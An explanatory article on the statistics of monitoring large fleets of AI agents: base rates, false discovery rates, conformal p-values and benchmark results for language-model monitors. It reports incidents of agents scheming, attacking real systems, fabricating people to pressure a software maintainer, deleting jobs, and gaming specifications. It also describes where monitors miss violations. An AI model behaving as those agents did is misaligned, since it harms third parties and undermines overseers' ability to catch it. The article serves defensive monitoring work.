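# Separating real anomalies from chance when monitoring thousands of AI agents

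## Why do well-behaved agents set off so many alarms?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, such as reading files, running commands, searching the web and sending messages, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. Companies run so many agents that people can read only a small fraction of what they do, so automated monitors read most of it and flag the cases that look wrong. In screening for a rare disease, almost everybody is healthy, so even an accurate test flags more healthy people than sick ones. Monitoring agents has the same problem, and false alarms can outnumber real ones by a hundred to one or more.

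A *run* is one agent's work on one task, together with the stored transcript of what it read, wrote and did. Monitors check runs for scheming and policy violations. An agent schemes when it covertly pursues a goal its developers and users did not give it, while appearing to cooperate. It commits a policy violation when it breaks a rule its developer or operator set, for instance by switching off a permission check that slows it down, whether or not it hides this. A run that contains either is a *violation*, even if nobody notices.

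### From stored runs to human review

A monitor is usually another language model. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) built several in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*. Each one read the user's messages, the agent's actions and the output of its tools, wrote out some reasoning, and gave a suspicion score from 1 to 10. An operator picks a threshold, say 9, and every run that scores at least that high gets a *flag*, which means only that it deserves a closer look. People, or a slower and more expensive second monitor, then review as many flagged runs as the *review budget* allows.

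Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a working system of this kind. In April 2026 the company, which develops the Claude models, used two monitors to check its own staff's use of agents. One covered only what the agent produced, including its reasoning, while the other also covered the instructions and data the agent had received. Each flagged about 1% of the traffic it checked, and a second stage discarded 95% of the flags from the monitor with more information. Software summarised the most worrying of the remaining cases, and researchers read on the order of 50 runs a week. They were still reading about 50 a week in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's later report. The monitors checked some kinds of traffic in full and others at rates as low as 0.02%, and changing the alarm threshold cannot flag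 a run that no monitor has checked.

### One hundred thousand runs, ten violations

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs in a week, and 10 of them are violations. The monitor reads all of them. It catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary runs. Every run then ends in one of four ways:

| | Monitor flags the run | Monitor passes the run |
|---|---|---|
| Violation (10 runs) | True alarm: 9 | Miss: 1 |
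| Ordinary run (99,990 runs) | False alarm: about 1,000 | Correct pass: about 98,990 |

This table is based on three rates. The *base rate* is the share of all runs that are violations, here 0.01%. *Power* is the probability that the monitor flags a real violation, here 90%. The *false positive rate* is the probability that it flags an ordinary run, here 1%. Only nine of the monitor's roughly 1,009 flags are real violations, just under 1%, even though most people would call a monitor with this power and false positive rate good.

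The nine true alarms come out of a pool of ten runs and the thousand false ones out of a pool of nearly a hundred thousand. A small fraction of a huge pool swamps a large fraction of a tiny one. In symbols:

$$\text{share of flags that are real} = \frac{\text{base rate} \times \text{power}}{\text{base rate} \times \text{power} + (1 - \text{base rate}) \times \text{false positive rate}}$$

If the monitor kept its power at 90% while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of ordinary runs, false alarms would fall to about 100 and 8% of flags would be real. At 0.01%, there would be about 10 false alarms beside the nine true ones, and 47% of flags would be real. As a rough rule from the formula, about half of flags are real when the false positive rate equals the base rate. To reach that level for a behavior that occurs in one run in a million, a monitor could wrongly flag only about one ordinary run in a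 million.

A base rate of 0.01% is not an extravagant assumption. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that monitoring of its model Claude Opus 5 had caught attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic gave the same ceiling for misconduct by another model, Claude Mythos 5.1. (A completion is a single response from the model. One run can contain hundreds, so the rate per run may be higher.)

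Some searches flag far more transcripts for each real incident. Later in 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for cases like four known incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. A first pass picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents again, which involved seven runs in all, and nothing else as severe. The first pass wasn't meant to detect misconduct, so the rest of the 9.2 million shouldn't be counted as false alarms, but Claude still had to review them.

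Tests of monitors tend to hide the problem because they need plenty of violations to measure anything. Storf and colleagues split their test data evenly between scheming and harmless runs. With such a split, the same monitor from the example would raise 45,000 true alarms and 500 false ones, so 99% of its flags would be real. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of summing up a monitor in one score that depends on the mix of test cases. It argues that benchmarks set the base rate far above anything in real use, so the score is a poor guide to how the monitor will do there. For this reason, Storf and colleagues compared their monitors mainly at low false positive rates.

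### What a suspicious score does and does not mean

Statisticians describe this as a hypothesis test on each run. The *null hypothesis* is that the run is ordinary and its score arose by chance. The *p-value* is the probability that an ordinary run would score at least as high as this one. If one ordinary run in a thousand scores 9 or more, a run that scores 9 has a p-value of 0.001.

A p-value is calculated by assuming the run is ordinary, so a p-value of 0.001 does not mean there is a 0.1% chance that the agent did nothing wrong. A company that flags every run with a p-value of 0.001 or less has a false positive rate of 0.1%, but in the example 92% of its flags are on ordinary runs.

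Three measures of false alarms are easy to confuse, since each of them can go by the name "error rate":

- The false positive rate takes the ordinary runs and asks what share of them the monitor flags.
- The *false discovery rate*, or FDR, takes the flags and asks what share of them, on average, are false alarms.
- The *family-wise error rate* is the probability that the whole batch of runs produces even one false alarm.

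Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, calculates the chance of false alarms when AI systems test scientific hypotheses. A false alarm here is a reported discovery that is not real. If every null hypothesis is true and each of $m$ independent tests has a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^m$, which is above 64% for twenty tests and above 99% for a hundred. Sargsyan also simulated two thousand hypotheses, some of them true discoveries, and applied the same 5% threshold to each. Of the reported discoveries, 41% were false, so the FDR was about eight times the false positive rate.

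The FDR is defined as the expected value of $V / \max(R, 1)$, where $V$ is the number of false alarms and $R$ is the number of flags. The maximum prevents division by zero, so a batch with no flags has a value of zero. An FDR of 10% is an average over many batches, so the share of false alarms among any one week's flags may be higher or lower.

The family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm, is usually the wrong thing to control when monitoring a fleet of agents. Even at a false positive rate of 0.01%, a week with 99,990 ordinary runs is almost certain to produce a false alarm. Keeping the chance of any below 5% would require a false positive rate of about one in two million. Reviewers can tolerate some false alarms and care more about whether the next file in the queue is likely to be worth their time. The false discovery rate (FDR) is more useful to them because it measures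 the expected share of flagged runs that are false alarms.

### Why not raise the threshold?

The improvement from 1% to 47% assumed that the monitor would still catch 90% of violations as its false positive rate fell. A better monitor might achieve this, but raising the threshold on the same monitor generally will not, because the scores of ordinary runs and violations overlap. A coding agent doing legitimate work deletes files, opens password stores and works around broken tools, and some of this looks more suspicious than careful sabotage. A threshold high enough to exclude those legitimate runs also excludes the violations that scored below them.

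A simple model shows how fast the loss can come. Let the scores of ordinary runs follow a bell curve, and let the scores of violations follow another of the same width further up the scale, placed so that the monitor catches 90% of violations at a false positive rate of 1%. Raising the threshold then gives these averages for the 100,000 runs:

| False positive rate | False alarms | True alarms (of 10 violations) | Share of flags that are real |
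|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9.0 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 7.0 | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 4.6 | 31% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 0.00005% | 0.05 | 1.0 | 95% |

The threshold in the bottom row keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. Its queue is almost empty and almost entirely accurate, but nine out of ten violations go unread. Real scores may not follow bell curves, and test data give the least reliable estimates at the far ends of the curves, which matter most here. Whatever the shape of the curves, a stricter threshold on the same scores can never catch more violations.

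Sometimes a company cannot set the threshold high enough to avoid false alarms. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that monitors give only a limited number of different scores, and that some ordinary runs get the highest one. If 0.2% of ordinary runs score 10 out of 10, even a company that flags only runs with that score will get 200 false alarms a week in the example.

In practice, according to the same paper, operators tend to choose a threshold by how many runs people can examine, not by what share of flags they would like to be real. It cites 2024 work by Greenblatt and colleagues on AI control, the study of safeguards meant to hold even against a model that is trying to defeat them. Auditors in that work could examine 2% of runs, which would be 2,000 a week in the example. A team that can read only 50 a week needs a much stricter threshold. Under the bell-curve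 model, the flagged runs would then include about 44 false alarms and six violations, and the other four violations would never reach a person. This is still better than keeping the looser threshold and reading 50 of its 1,009 flags at random, which would find less than half a violation a week on average.

A second stage of review can do better than a higher threshold because it adds information, by reading more of the run or reading it more carefully. If a second stage removed 95% of the thousand false alarms and kept all nine true ones, about 15% of the remaining alarms would be real. But it can also discard real problems. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* mentions two incidents in which the model Claude Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both, but the second stage forwarded neither. Anthropic thought this was probably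 because the second stage prioritised more dangerous kinds of behaviour.

People also dismiss true alarms. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated checks on its training environments, the practice tasks on which its models learn. Each flag needed a human decision, and by spring 2026 faults were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic said it would tighten the criteria for dismissing a flag and expected to make the checks more precise. It did not say that a run of false alarms had made the reviewers careless.

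### Lucky fund managers

The analysis so far has treated each run separately. A group of runs that share a model, a set of instructions, tools or a customer is called a *configuration*, and its runs may share a tendency to misbehave. A company might therefore look for configurations with more flags than expected, but it would then face a problem that investors have had for a long time.

If 3,000 fund managers with no skill each have an even and independent chance of beating the market in any year, about 94 of them will beat it five years in a row. An investor who meets one of the 94 cannot tell from the record alone whether the manager is lucky or talented. If 150 managers have perfect records where luck would produce about 94, some of the 150 are probably skilled, although the count does not identify them. Methods for telling skilled managers from lucky ones build on this comparison between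 actual results and those expected from luck alone.

If a monitor with a 1% false positive rate checks 100 runs from each of 3,000 well-behaved configurations, the average configuration will get one flag. If the false alarms are independent, about 55 configurations will get four or more by chance, and an investigator looking at the worst of them would see several times the normal rate of suspicious runs. If 80 configurations got four or more flags, chance would account for only about 55 of them.

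## What does "by chance" mean for an AI agent?

An investigator examining one of those configurations may want to know whether the agent broke a rule in a particular run (an event) or whether the configuration breaks rules more often than others do (a tendency). People often treat these as the same question, but chance plays a different role in each.

For a single run, "by chance" means that the run was ordinary and the monitor happened to give it a high score. Reading the transcript may settle whether that is what happened. For a configuration, it means that its agents are no more prone to violations than any others, and the number of violations happened to be high that week. Any violations that week still happened, but they give no reason to expect another high number.

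Fund managers are different people, and some may be better than others, but all instances of an AI model share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Two instances with the same instructions and tools differ only in the work they are given and in the randomness with which the model picks each word. An instance that deletes a customer's database does real harm, but it may be no different from thousands that did not. If so, shutting it down leaves the same tendency in all the others. It therefore makes more sense to look for a tendency in configurations, meaning combinations of model, instructions and tools, than in individual instances.

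### One incident, two questions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, faced both questions in July 2026. It gave seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with internet access on and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. Staff established that this had happened by running automated scans and reading the transcripts, without needing statistics.

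The tendency was harder to determine, and AISI wrote that it "cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is" in other settings. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, so the same weights produced 34 runs without any. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports the nine runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in one of 35 runs, and the other five models took none in their 44 runs.

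If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to this, and the ten bad runs fell at random among their 78 runs, Mythos 5 would get nine or more of them about 1.7% of the time. This figure overstates the evidence for a difference between the models because the calculation treats the runs as independent, and they weren't. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, and a faulty prompt in a number of runs led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going out of bounds.

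A better way to study a tendency is to recreate the situation and run it many times. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) did this with simulated versions of the exercise. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

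### Five thousand configurations

Most companies don't have time to recreate every suspicious situation, so they start by counting flags. Suppose a company has 5,000 configurations and each completes 2,000 runs. The monitor usually flags 0.5% of runs, so an ordinary configuration should collect about 10 flags, but one configuration has 22.

If flags on ordinary runs arrive independently and at the same rate everywhere, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. With an average of 10, the probability of 22 or more is

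$$P(X \ge 22) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{21} \frac{e^{-10}\, 10^k}{k!} \approx 0.0007$$

This probability, 0.0007, is the configuration's p-value. It isn't strong evidence on its own, because the company has 5,000 configurations. Even if all of them were ordinary, an average of 3.5 (5,000 × 0.0007) would reach 22 flags by chance.

| Flags | Probability that an ordinary configuration gets at least this many | Expected number among 5,000 ordinary configurations |
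|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.4% | 71 |
| 20 | 0.35% | 17 |
| 22 | 0.07% | 3.5 |
| 25 | 0.005% | 0.2 |
| 28 | 0.0002% | 0.01 |

If an engineer suspected this configuration before seeing its flag count, say because it had just received a new tool, the p-value of 0.0007 needs no adjustment. It does need adjustment if someone sorted 5,000 configurations by flag count and picked from the top, because a fleet of that many entirely ordinary configurations would have at least one with 22 or more flags 97% of the time.

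Fresh runs can help tell the two cases apart. The company could let the configuration complete another 2,000 runs and count only the new flags, since it picked the configuration because of the old ones. An ordinary configuration would get 16 or more new flags 5% of the time. One with a true flag rate of 1.1%, the rate suggested by 22 flags in 2,000 runs, would do so 92% of the time. But the company has to wait for these runs, and a configuration that really is worse keeps working in the meantime.

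### Ranking a run against ordinary ones

The Poisson calculation started from a known flag rate. To get a p-value for a single run, an investigator needs to know how often ordinary runs score as high as it did, and a rating of 9 out of 10 from a language model doesn't carry that information. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analysed a simple way to obtain it. The investigator takes a set of $n$ runs known to be ordinary, the reference runs, has the monitor score them, and checks where the new run would rank among them. The result is a *conformal p-value*:

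$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of reference runs that score at least as high as the new run}}{n + 1}$$

If four of 999 reference runs score at least as high as the new run, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. Adding 1 to both counts includes the new run itself and prevents a p-value of zero.

If the new run is ordinary, the chance of a p-value of $t$ or less is at most $t$, for any $t$. Suppose we sort the new run and the 999 others by score. An ordinary run is equally likely to land in any position, so its probability of landing in the top five is 5 in 1,000. This argument doesn't assume that the scores follow any particular distribution, such as the bell curves used earlier. The p-values would be valid even if the monitor scored runs at random, although such a monitor would be useless for finding violations.

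The argument assumes that an ordinary new run is equally likely to rank anywhere among the reference runs. Statisticians call this *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the reference runs and the new run would not change the probability of any set of scores. Roughly, nothing about an ordinary new run makes it likely to score higher or lower than the reference runs. This can fail if developers tuned the monitor on the reference runs, because those runs may then score unusually low. The reference runs therefore have to be ones the developers did not use.

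The method can work very well when the assumption holds. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) reports a test on a standard space shuttle dataset, using 1,000 reference cases. The test aimed to keep false alarms to at most 20% of flags. In the results, 18% of flags were false alarms, and the method caught 99% of the anomalies. A monitor whose scores overlap as much as in the bell-curve example would catch far fewer anomalies while keeping the share of false alarms that low.

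### How small can a p-value get?

With 9,999 reference runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 10,000. A run that scores slightly higher than every reference run gets the same p-value as one that scores far higher. In the earlier example of 100,000 runs and 10 violations, about ten ordinary runs would get this smallest p-value by chance. The p-values can't separate those runs from the violations, though the raw scores might. A p-value of one in a million requires at least 999,999 reference runs.

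This can make a perfect monitor miss nearly all anomalies. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 new cases and 1,000 reference cases. It uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard way to choose flags that a later section explains, and allows an average of up to 10% of flags to be false alarms. If the batch held ten anomalies that all scored higher than every ordinary case, the procedure would find all ten. If it held five, the procedure would find only 3% of them on average. A better monitor would not help, because the smallest available p-value is too large for five cases to pass.

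Chance also affects the reference set. Suppose a company flags only runs that outscore all 9,999 reference runs. Its cutoff is then the score of a single run, and another sample would have given a different cutoff. The company would get ten false alarms per 100,000 runs on average over all the samples it might have drawn. But about one company in twenty would draw a set that leads to more than 30, and it would keep getting them every week until it changed the set. Bates and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only on average over reference sets, so it doesn't protect a company that has drawn an unlucky one. They constructed stricter p-values that are valid for, say, 90% of the companies that use them, but these have less power to detect real anomalies.

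A shared reference set also complicates the tendency question. An investigator might pool the p-values of all 2,000 runs from one configuration to see whether they look suspicious together. If the reference runs happened to score low, all of those p-values are too small at once. Bates and colleagues proved that Fisher's combination test, a common way of pooling p-values, then gives too many false alarms. With three times as many new runs as reference runs, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 20.5% of the time. With 2,000 new runs and 9,999 reference runs, the same formula gives about 6.7%, which many investigators could accept.

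### When the work changes

A company might collect its reference runs when its agents mostly edit code, before customers begin to use the agents for payroll. Ordinary payroll work involves passwords and bank details, so it gets higher scores than ordinary coding. If 1% of the reference runs score 8 or more but 5% of ordinary payroll runs do, a company that flags every run with a p-value of 0.01 or less will flag 5% of its ordinary payroll runs. If the new work instead looks less suspicious than the old, the p-values will be too large, and the company will miss violations that would have stood out among similar runs.

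One repair is to weight the reference runs. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each reference case by how much more or less common its kind has become. If payroll work was 5% of the reference runs and is now 20% of all runs, each payroll run in the reference set counts four times as much as before, and each other run counts about 0.84 times as much. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023) applies the same idea to p-values. The repair works if the mix of tasks is the only thing that has changed. It can't help with a kind of task that the reference set doesn't contain, or with a new model that does the old tasks differently. Hennhöfer and Preisach note that heavy weights on high-scoring reference cases also limit how small the p-values of real anomalies can get.

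A simpler fix is to rank payroll runs only against other payroll runs. But 9,999 reference runs divided evenly among 50 kinds of work leave about 200 for each, so the smallest possible p-value rises to about 1 in 200. Narrower comparisons are fairer, but they need many more reference runs to produce p-values small enough to be useful.

### When the reference runs aren't clean

The method requires runs known to be ordinary, but no company has read enough transcripts to be sure its runs are ordinary. Even a careful search can miss violations. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents it had found by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts from security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. In August the company found a fourth incident in that set, dating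 from January.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, studied the effect of undetected violations in the reference set. These usually score higher than ordinary runs, so they raise the p-values of new violations, and the monitor misses more new violations as a result. At a base rate of 0.01%, a set of 9,999 unread runs contains about one violation on average. If that one scores very high, every new violation that scores lower gets a p-value of at least 2 in 10,000, and a company that flags only at 1 in 10,000 would miss all of these.

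Violations left in the reference set raise the false positive rate only if they tend to score lower than ordinary runs, as a careful saboteur's might. A formula from Bashari and colleagues implies that the increase is small. If 1% of the reference runs are violations, the rate can grow by at most about a hundredth of its value, for example from 1% to 1.01%. For someone monitoring agents, the main danger of a contaminated reference set is therefore missed violations.

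Cleaning the reference set by deleting its highest-scoring runs unread can make many ordinary new runs look anomalous. Suppose a company deletes the top 100 of its 9,999 reference runs, and nearly all of those 100 were ordinary. Any new run that scores in the usual top 1% now outscores everything left in the set and gets the smallest possible p-value. In a week of 100,000 runs, about 1,000 ordinary runs would get that p-value, compared with ten before the deletion. Bashari and colleagues recommend having people read the highest-scoring reference runs, perhaps 50 of them, and remove only the confirmed anomalies. In their experiments on real datasets, this method found more anomalies without a notable rise in false alarms. The improvement was largest when the tolerated false positive rate was low and the set held few anomalies, which is also the situation of a company monitoring agents. The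 method still depends on readers who can recognise a violation.

### Tied scores

Language-model monitors often give many runs the same score. The conformal formula counts every reference run that scores at least as high as the new one, so ties make the p-value larger. If 20 of 9,999 reference runs score 10 out of 10, a new run that scores 10 has a p-value of 21 in 10,000, which is the lowest any run can get.

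*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* calls this limit the *saturation floor*. It is the share of harmless runs that get the highest score, and the monitor's false positive rate can't fall below it unless the monitor flags nothing. The floor can be high. The benchmark includes tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. In these tests, one monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation gave the top score of 10 to 63% of the harmless transcripts, so a 10 from that monitor had a p-value of about 0.63.

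Even when a monitor's lowest possible false positive rate is low, the next rate up can be much higher. Claude Haiku 4.5, monitoring for attacks that split a harmful job into innocent-looking steps, gave only whole-number scores, so there was no threshold between 9 and 10. A threshold of 9 wrongly flagged about 14% of harmless transcripts, while a threshold of 10 flagged none of them but caught only 55% of the harmful ones. The benchmark also tested three basic monitor designs, all running on one model, against both kinds of attack. With false positives limited to 2%, five of the six combinations had no usable threshold.

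Averaging several scores from the monitor makes ties less common. The benchmark averaged five scores for most of its models, so scores moved in steps of 0.2. Another option is to break ties at random, for instance by adding a little noise to each score. This makes small p-values possible again but adds no information. If 63% of harmless runs share the top score and the company can flag only 2%, each run with the top score, violation or not, has about a one in thirty chance of being flagged.

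Counting the distinct scores is also an easy way to detect a broken monitor. When one model in the benchmark ran with its extended reasoning left on, it used up its word allowance before it reached a score, and each failure counted as the lowest score. The monitor did no better than a coin flip, and the number of distinct scores fell from 303 to 10.

### Errors that repeat

The 63% figure had little to do with chance. Every transcript in that test contained a hidden malicious instruction, which the agent ignored in the harmless ones. The monitor rated the intent of everything in the conversation, so it counted the attacker's instruction against an agent that had done nothing wrong, and it would do so again on similar transcripts.

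The researchers fixed this by having the same model read the same conversations but rate only what the agent was doing at each step. It then caught 99.7% of successful injections with at most 10% false positives. No threshold could have achieved this with the original monitor, because it gave 63% of the harmless runs the highest score.

Refusals caused a similar error. The researchers rewrote the endings of harmful transcripts so that the agent declined at the first harmful step. With most of the models they tried, the intent-judging monitor scored the refusal between 8 and 9.3, apparently because an agent that declines to help with fraud confirms that somebody has asked for fraud. Monitors that rated the agent's actions almost never flagged the refusal. But with most models they still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts for earlier steps, although their thresholds were set to flag no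 more than 10% of ordinary harmless transcripts. A company might well want to see these transcripts because the user asked for something harmful, but they would be misleading as evidence about the agent.

P-values don't correct errors of this kind. If the reference runs contain the misread pattern as often as the new runs do, the p-values stay valid, but harmless runs crowd the top of the ranking and make violations harder to spot. If one configuration's runs contain the pattern more often than the reference runs do, its p-values will be too small, and the configuration will appear to be committing violations even if it isn't.

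More data can make a well-behaved agent look worse. Suppose the configuration with 22 flags serves a customer whose inbox is full of injection attempts, all of which the agent ignores. After 20,000 runs, it would have about 220 flags where 100 were expected, too many to plausibly attribute to chance. This would show that the monitor flags this configuration more often than others, but somebody would have to read the flagged runs to find out whether its agents also break more rules.

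## How often are monitors wrong, and what have scans of real agents found?

The earlier example assumed a monitor that caught 90% of violations and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary runs. Researchers measure real rates by testing monitors on cases whose answers are known, and the results vary widely between monitors and between kinds of misbehaviour. Companies have also scanned the records of agents at work. These scans have found serious incidents, but they can't give a miss rate, because nobody has a list of the violations they should have found.

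### Twenty-two monitors on one test

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, ran 22 language models as monitors on the same 3,010 cases. The cases come in pairs, with one task and two responses to it, only one of which misbehaves. Exactly half the cases are therefore bad. They cover three kinds of misbehaviour:

- Safety and permission violations (1,172 cases), such as writing insecure code or complying with a harmful request.
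- Sycophancy and bias (962 cases), in which a hint in the prompt pushes a model into a wrong answer that it didn't give without the hint.
- Specification gaming (876 cases), in which a model exploits a loophole so that it appears to have done the task. Two experts had to agree before a response counted as gaming.

The miss rate is the share of bad responses that a monitor fails to flag, or one minus its power. It ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Commercial models such as GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed relatively few bad responses, while most open-weight models missed a large share. Monitors that missed fewer tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between the two rates was −0.54, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect trade-off).

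Moving a threshold also trades misses against false alarms, but the trade-off across models was only moderate because the models also differ in skill. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast balanced the two rates comparatively well, while many other models did worse than some competitor on both. A company using one of those other models could reduce both misses and false alarms by switching to a better one, which it could never do by moving a threshold.

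Error rates also varied with the kind of misbehaviour, and monitors missed safety and permission violations least often. Telling monitors to quote evidence for their verdicts reduced these misses further but sharply increased false alarms. Yang and colleagues suspect that the instruction encourages monitors to read too much into any alarming text that is easy to quote. Monitors missed many cases of sycophancy and raised few false alarms about it, whether or not they had to quote evidence. A hint can influence a whole line of reasoning without any single sentence being clear evidence of it.

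Training a monitor on known misbehaviour can make it worse at finding other kinds. Yang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on different parts of a collection of 153,581 labelled cases. Training on insecure code cut its miss rate on such code from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms, but the same monitor then missed 86% of specification gaming in coding tasks. Training on sycophancy lowered the miss rate almost everywhere, but the monitor wrongly flagged 64% to 93% of harmless responses. Even after training on the whole collection, it missed 70% of cases of a type of specification gaming absent from its training data, compared with 49% before training.

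This is a bad sign for catching schemers, since a company has few real examples of scheming to train on. A monitor could score almost perfectly on the company's known cases and still have become worse at catching new ones. It's less clear how large the problem is in the best current monitors, because Yang and colleagues mostly tested models that cost less than $10 per million output tokens. Many of their cases are also single answers or short pieces of code, whereas an agent's run can go on for hours.

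### Predicting a violation from its early steps

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict misbehaviour before it happens, whereas *AutoMonitor-Bench* shows them the misbehaviour itself. It contains 1,000 step-by-step accounts of tasks in fields such as politics and cybersecurity, and half of the accounts end in something unethical. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one. In one account of university admissions, somebody publishes criteria, revises the scoring weights and discusses which applicants would suit which professors. Each step looks proper, but together they prepare a plan to favour candidates with ties to particular professors.

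The researchers scored monitors with F1, which combines power with *precision*, the share of flags that are real:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{power}}{\text{precision} + \text{power}}$$

People averaged 0.907, and Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, scored 0.839. A simple classifier trained on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.774. Three versions of Qwen3Guard, a model built to filter unsafe text, scored between 0.175 and 0.261, so training on openly harmful material did not help them much here.

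One very small model, Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct, had an F1 score of exactly 0.667 in all five fields. It almost certainly flagged everything, which gives that score on this test because power is 1 and precision is 0.5. It still scored higher than all three versions of Qwen3Guard and the larger Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which averaged 0.510. If only 8% of cases ended badly, flagging everything would have a precision of 8% and an F1 of 0.148.

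People's flags would also be less reliable at a base rate of 8%. If their precision and power were both 0.907, matching their F1 score, they would have wrongly flagged about 9% of harmless cases. At the 8% base rate, only 46% of their flags would then be real. The score of 0.907 is also slightly inflated, because the researchers removed annotators who scored below 0.3. Pairs of annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

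The two benchmarks gave conflicting results on whether a monitor does better when it reasons at length before answering. In *PreAct-Bench*, turning on reasoning lowered the average scores of the Qwen3 models, with the largest drop, 0.208, for Qwen3-30B-A3B. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B missed far less misbehaviour than the non-reasoning version. Lengthy reasoning may help with misbehaviour that is already in the record and hurt when every step so far has an innocent explanation, but neither result proves this, so a company would have to test its own monitor with and without reasoning.

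### Auditing some actions instead of all of them

Monitoring every action of every agent is expensive. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) tested a cheaper method, in which simple rules check each action before the agent takes it. The rules look for signs in a single action, such as a suspicious pattern in a command, or for sequences, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. If an action triggers a rule, a language model (Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the tests) reads the agent's recent history and classifies the action as benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious verdict or three suspicious ones flag the run.

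The researchers replayed recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a set of simulated office tasks in which agents sometimes do harm. The test used 149 runs, of which 81 were unsafe:

| Arrangement | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs wrongly flagged | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 |
| Rules before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 |
| Rules after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 |

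The tuned rules cut the text the auditor processed by 69%, but the tuned version missed ten unsafe runs that the full audit caught. In five of those, no rule fired on the decisive action. Two of these actions were browser clicks recorded only by a number, so the rules couldn't check what the agent had clicked. In the other five, the auditor examined the relevant actions but judged them too mildly. Since the full audit caught only seven more unsafe runs in total, the tuned version must have caught three that the full audit missed.

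The drop in false alarms is less certain than it appears from the percentages, because it is a drop from eight to four out of 68 safe runs. With a sample of that size, the tuned version's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 14%. The tuned version also wrongly flagged 8 of 33 safe runs (24%) in a separate validation set. Across both sets, it raised 12 false alarms in 101 safe runs, about the same rate as the full audit had on the test set alone.

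Anthropic's safety filters sometimes refused the auditor's requests, mostly when the run contained something malicious, and Zhang and colleagues counted every refusal as a flag. That rule is sensible for a cautious company, but it means that some of the detections came from the filters. The 72.8% therefore measures the auditor and the filters together, and could change if the filters do.

The flagging rule might also work badly on longer runs. Each action the auditor examines gives an ordinary run another chance of a suspicious verdict, but the limit stays at three verdicts. If each ordinary action had a 1% chance of a suspicious verdict, independently of the others, a run with eight audited actions would reach the limit about 0.005% of the time, while a run with 300 would reach it 58% of the time. A company that took this rule from short test runs to agents that work all day would need to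 choose a new limit.

### The same monitors at realistic base rates

Balanced test sets make a monitor's precision look far better than it would be in a real fleet, as the first section explained. The formula given there converts the measured power and false positive rates into the share of flags that would be real at other base rates:

| Monitor | 50% base rate | 8% base rate | 0.01% base rate |
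|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit, Zhang and colleagues | 87% | 38% | 0.07% |
| Tuned rules, Zhang and colleagues | 93% | 52% | 0.12% |
| Monitor trained and tested on insecure code, Yang and colleagues | 97% | 74% | 0.3% |
| People in *PreAct-Bench*, with the assumption above | 91% | 46% | 0.1% |
| Flag everything | 50% | 8% | 0.01% |

In the earlier example of 100,000 runs and 10 violations, the tuned rules would catch about seven violations and raise about 5,900 false alarms. A team that reviewed 50 of the flagged runs at random each week would find a violation about once every 16 weeks.

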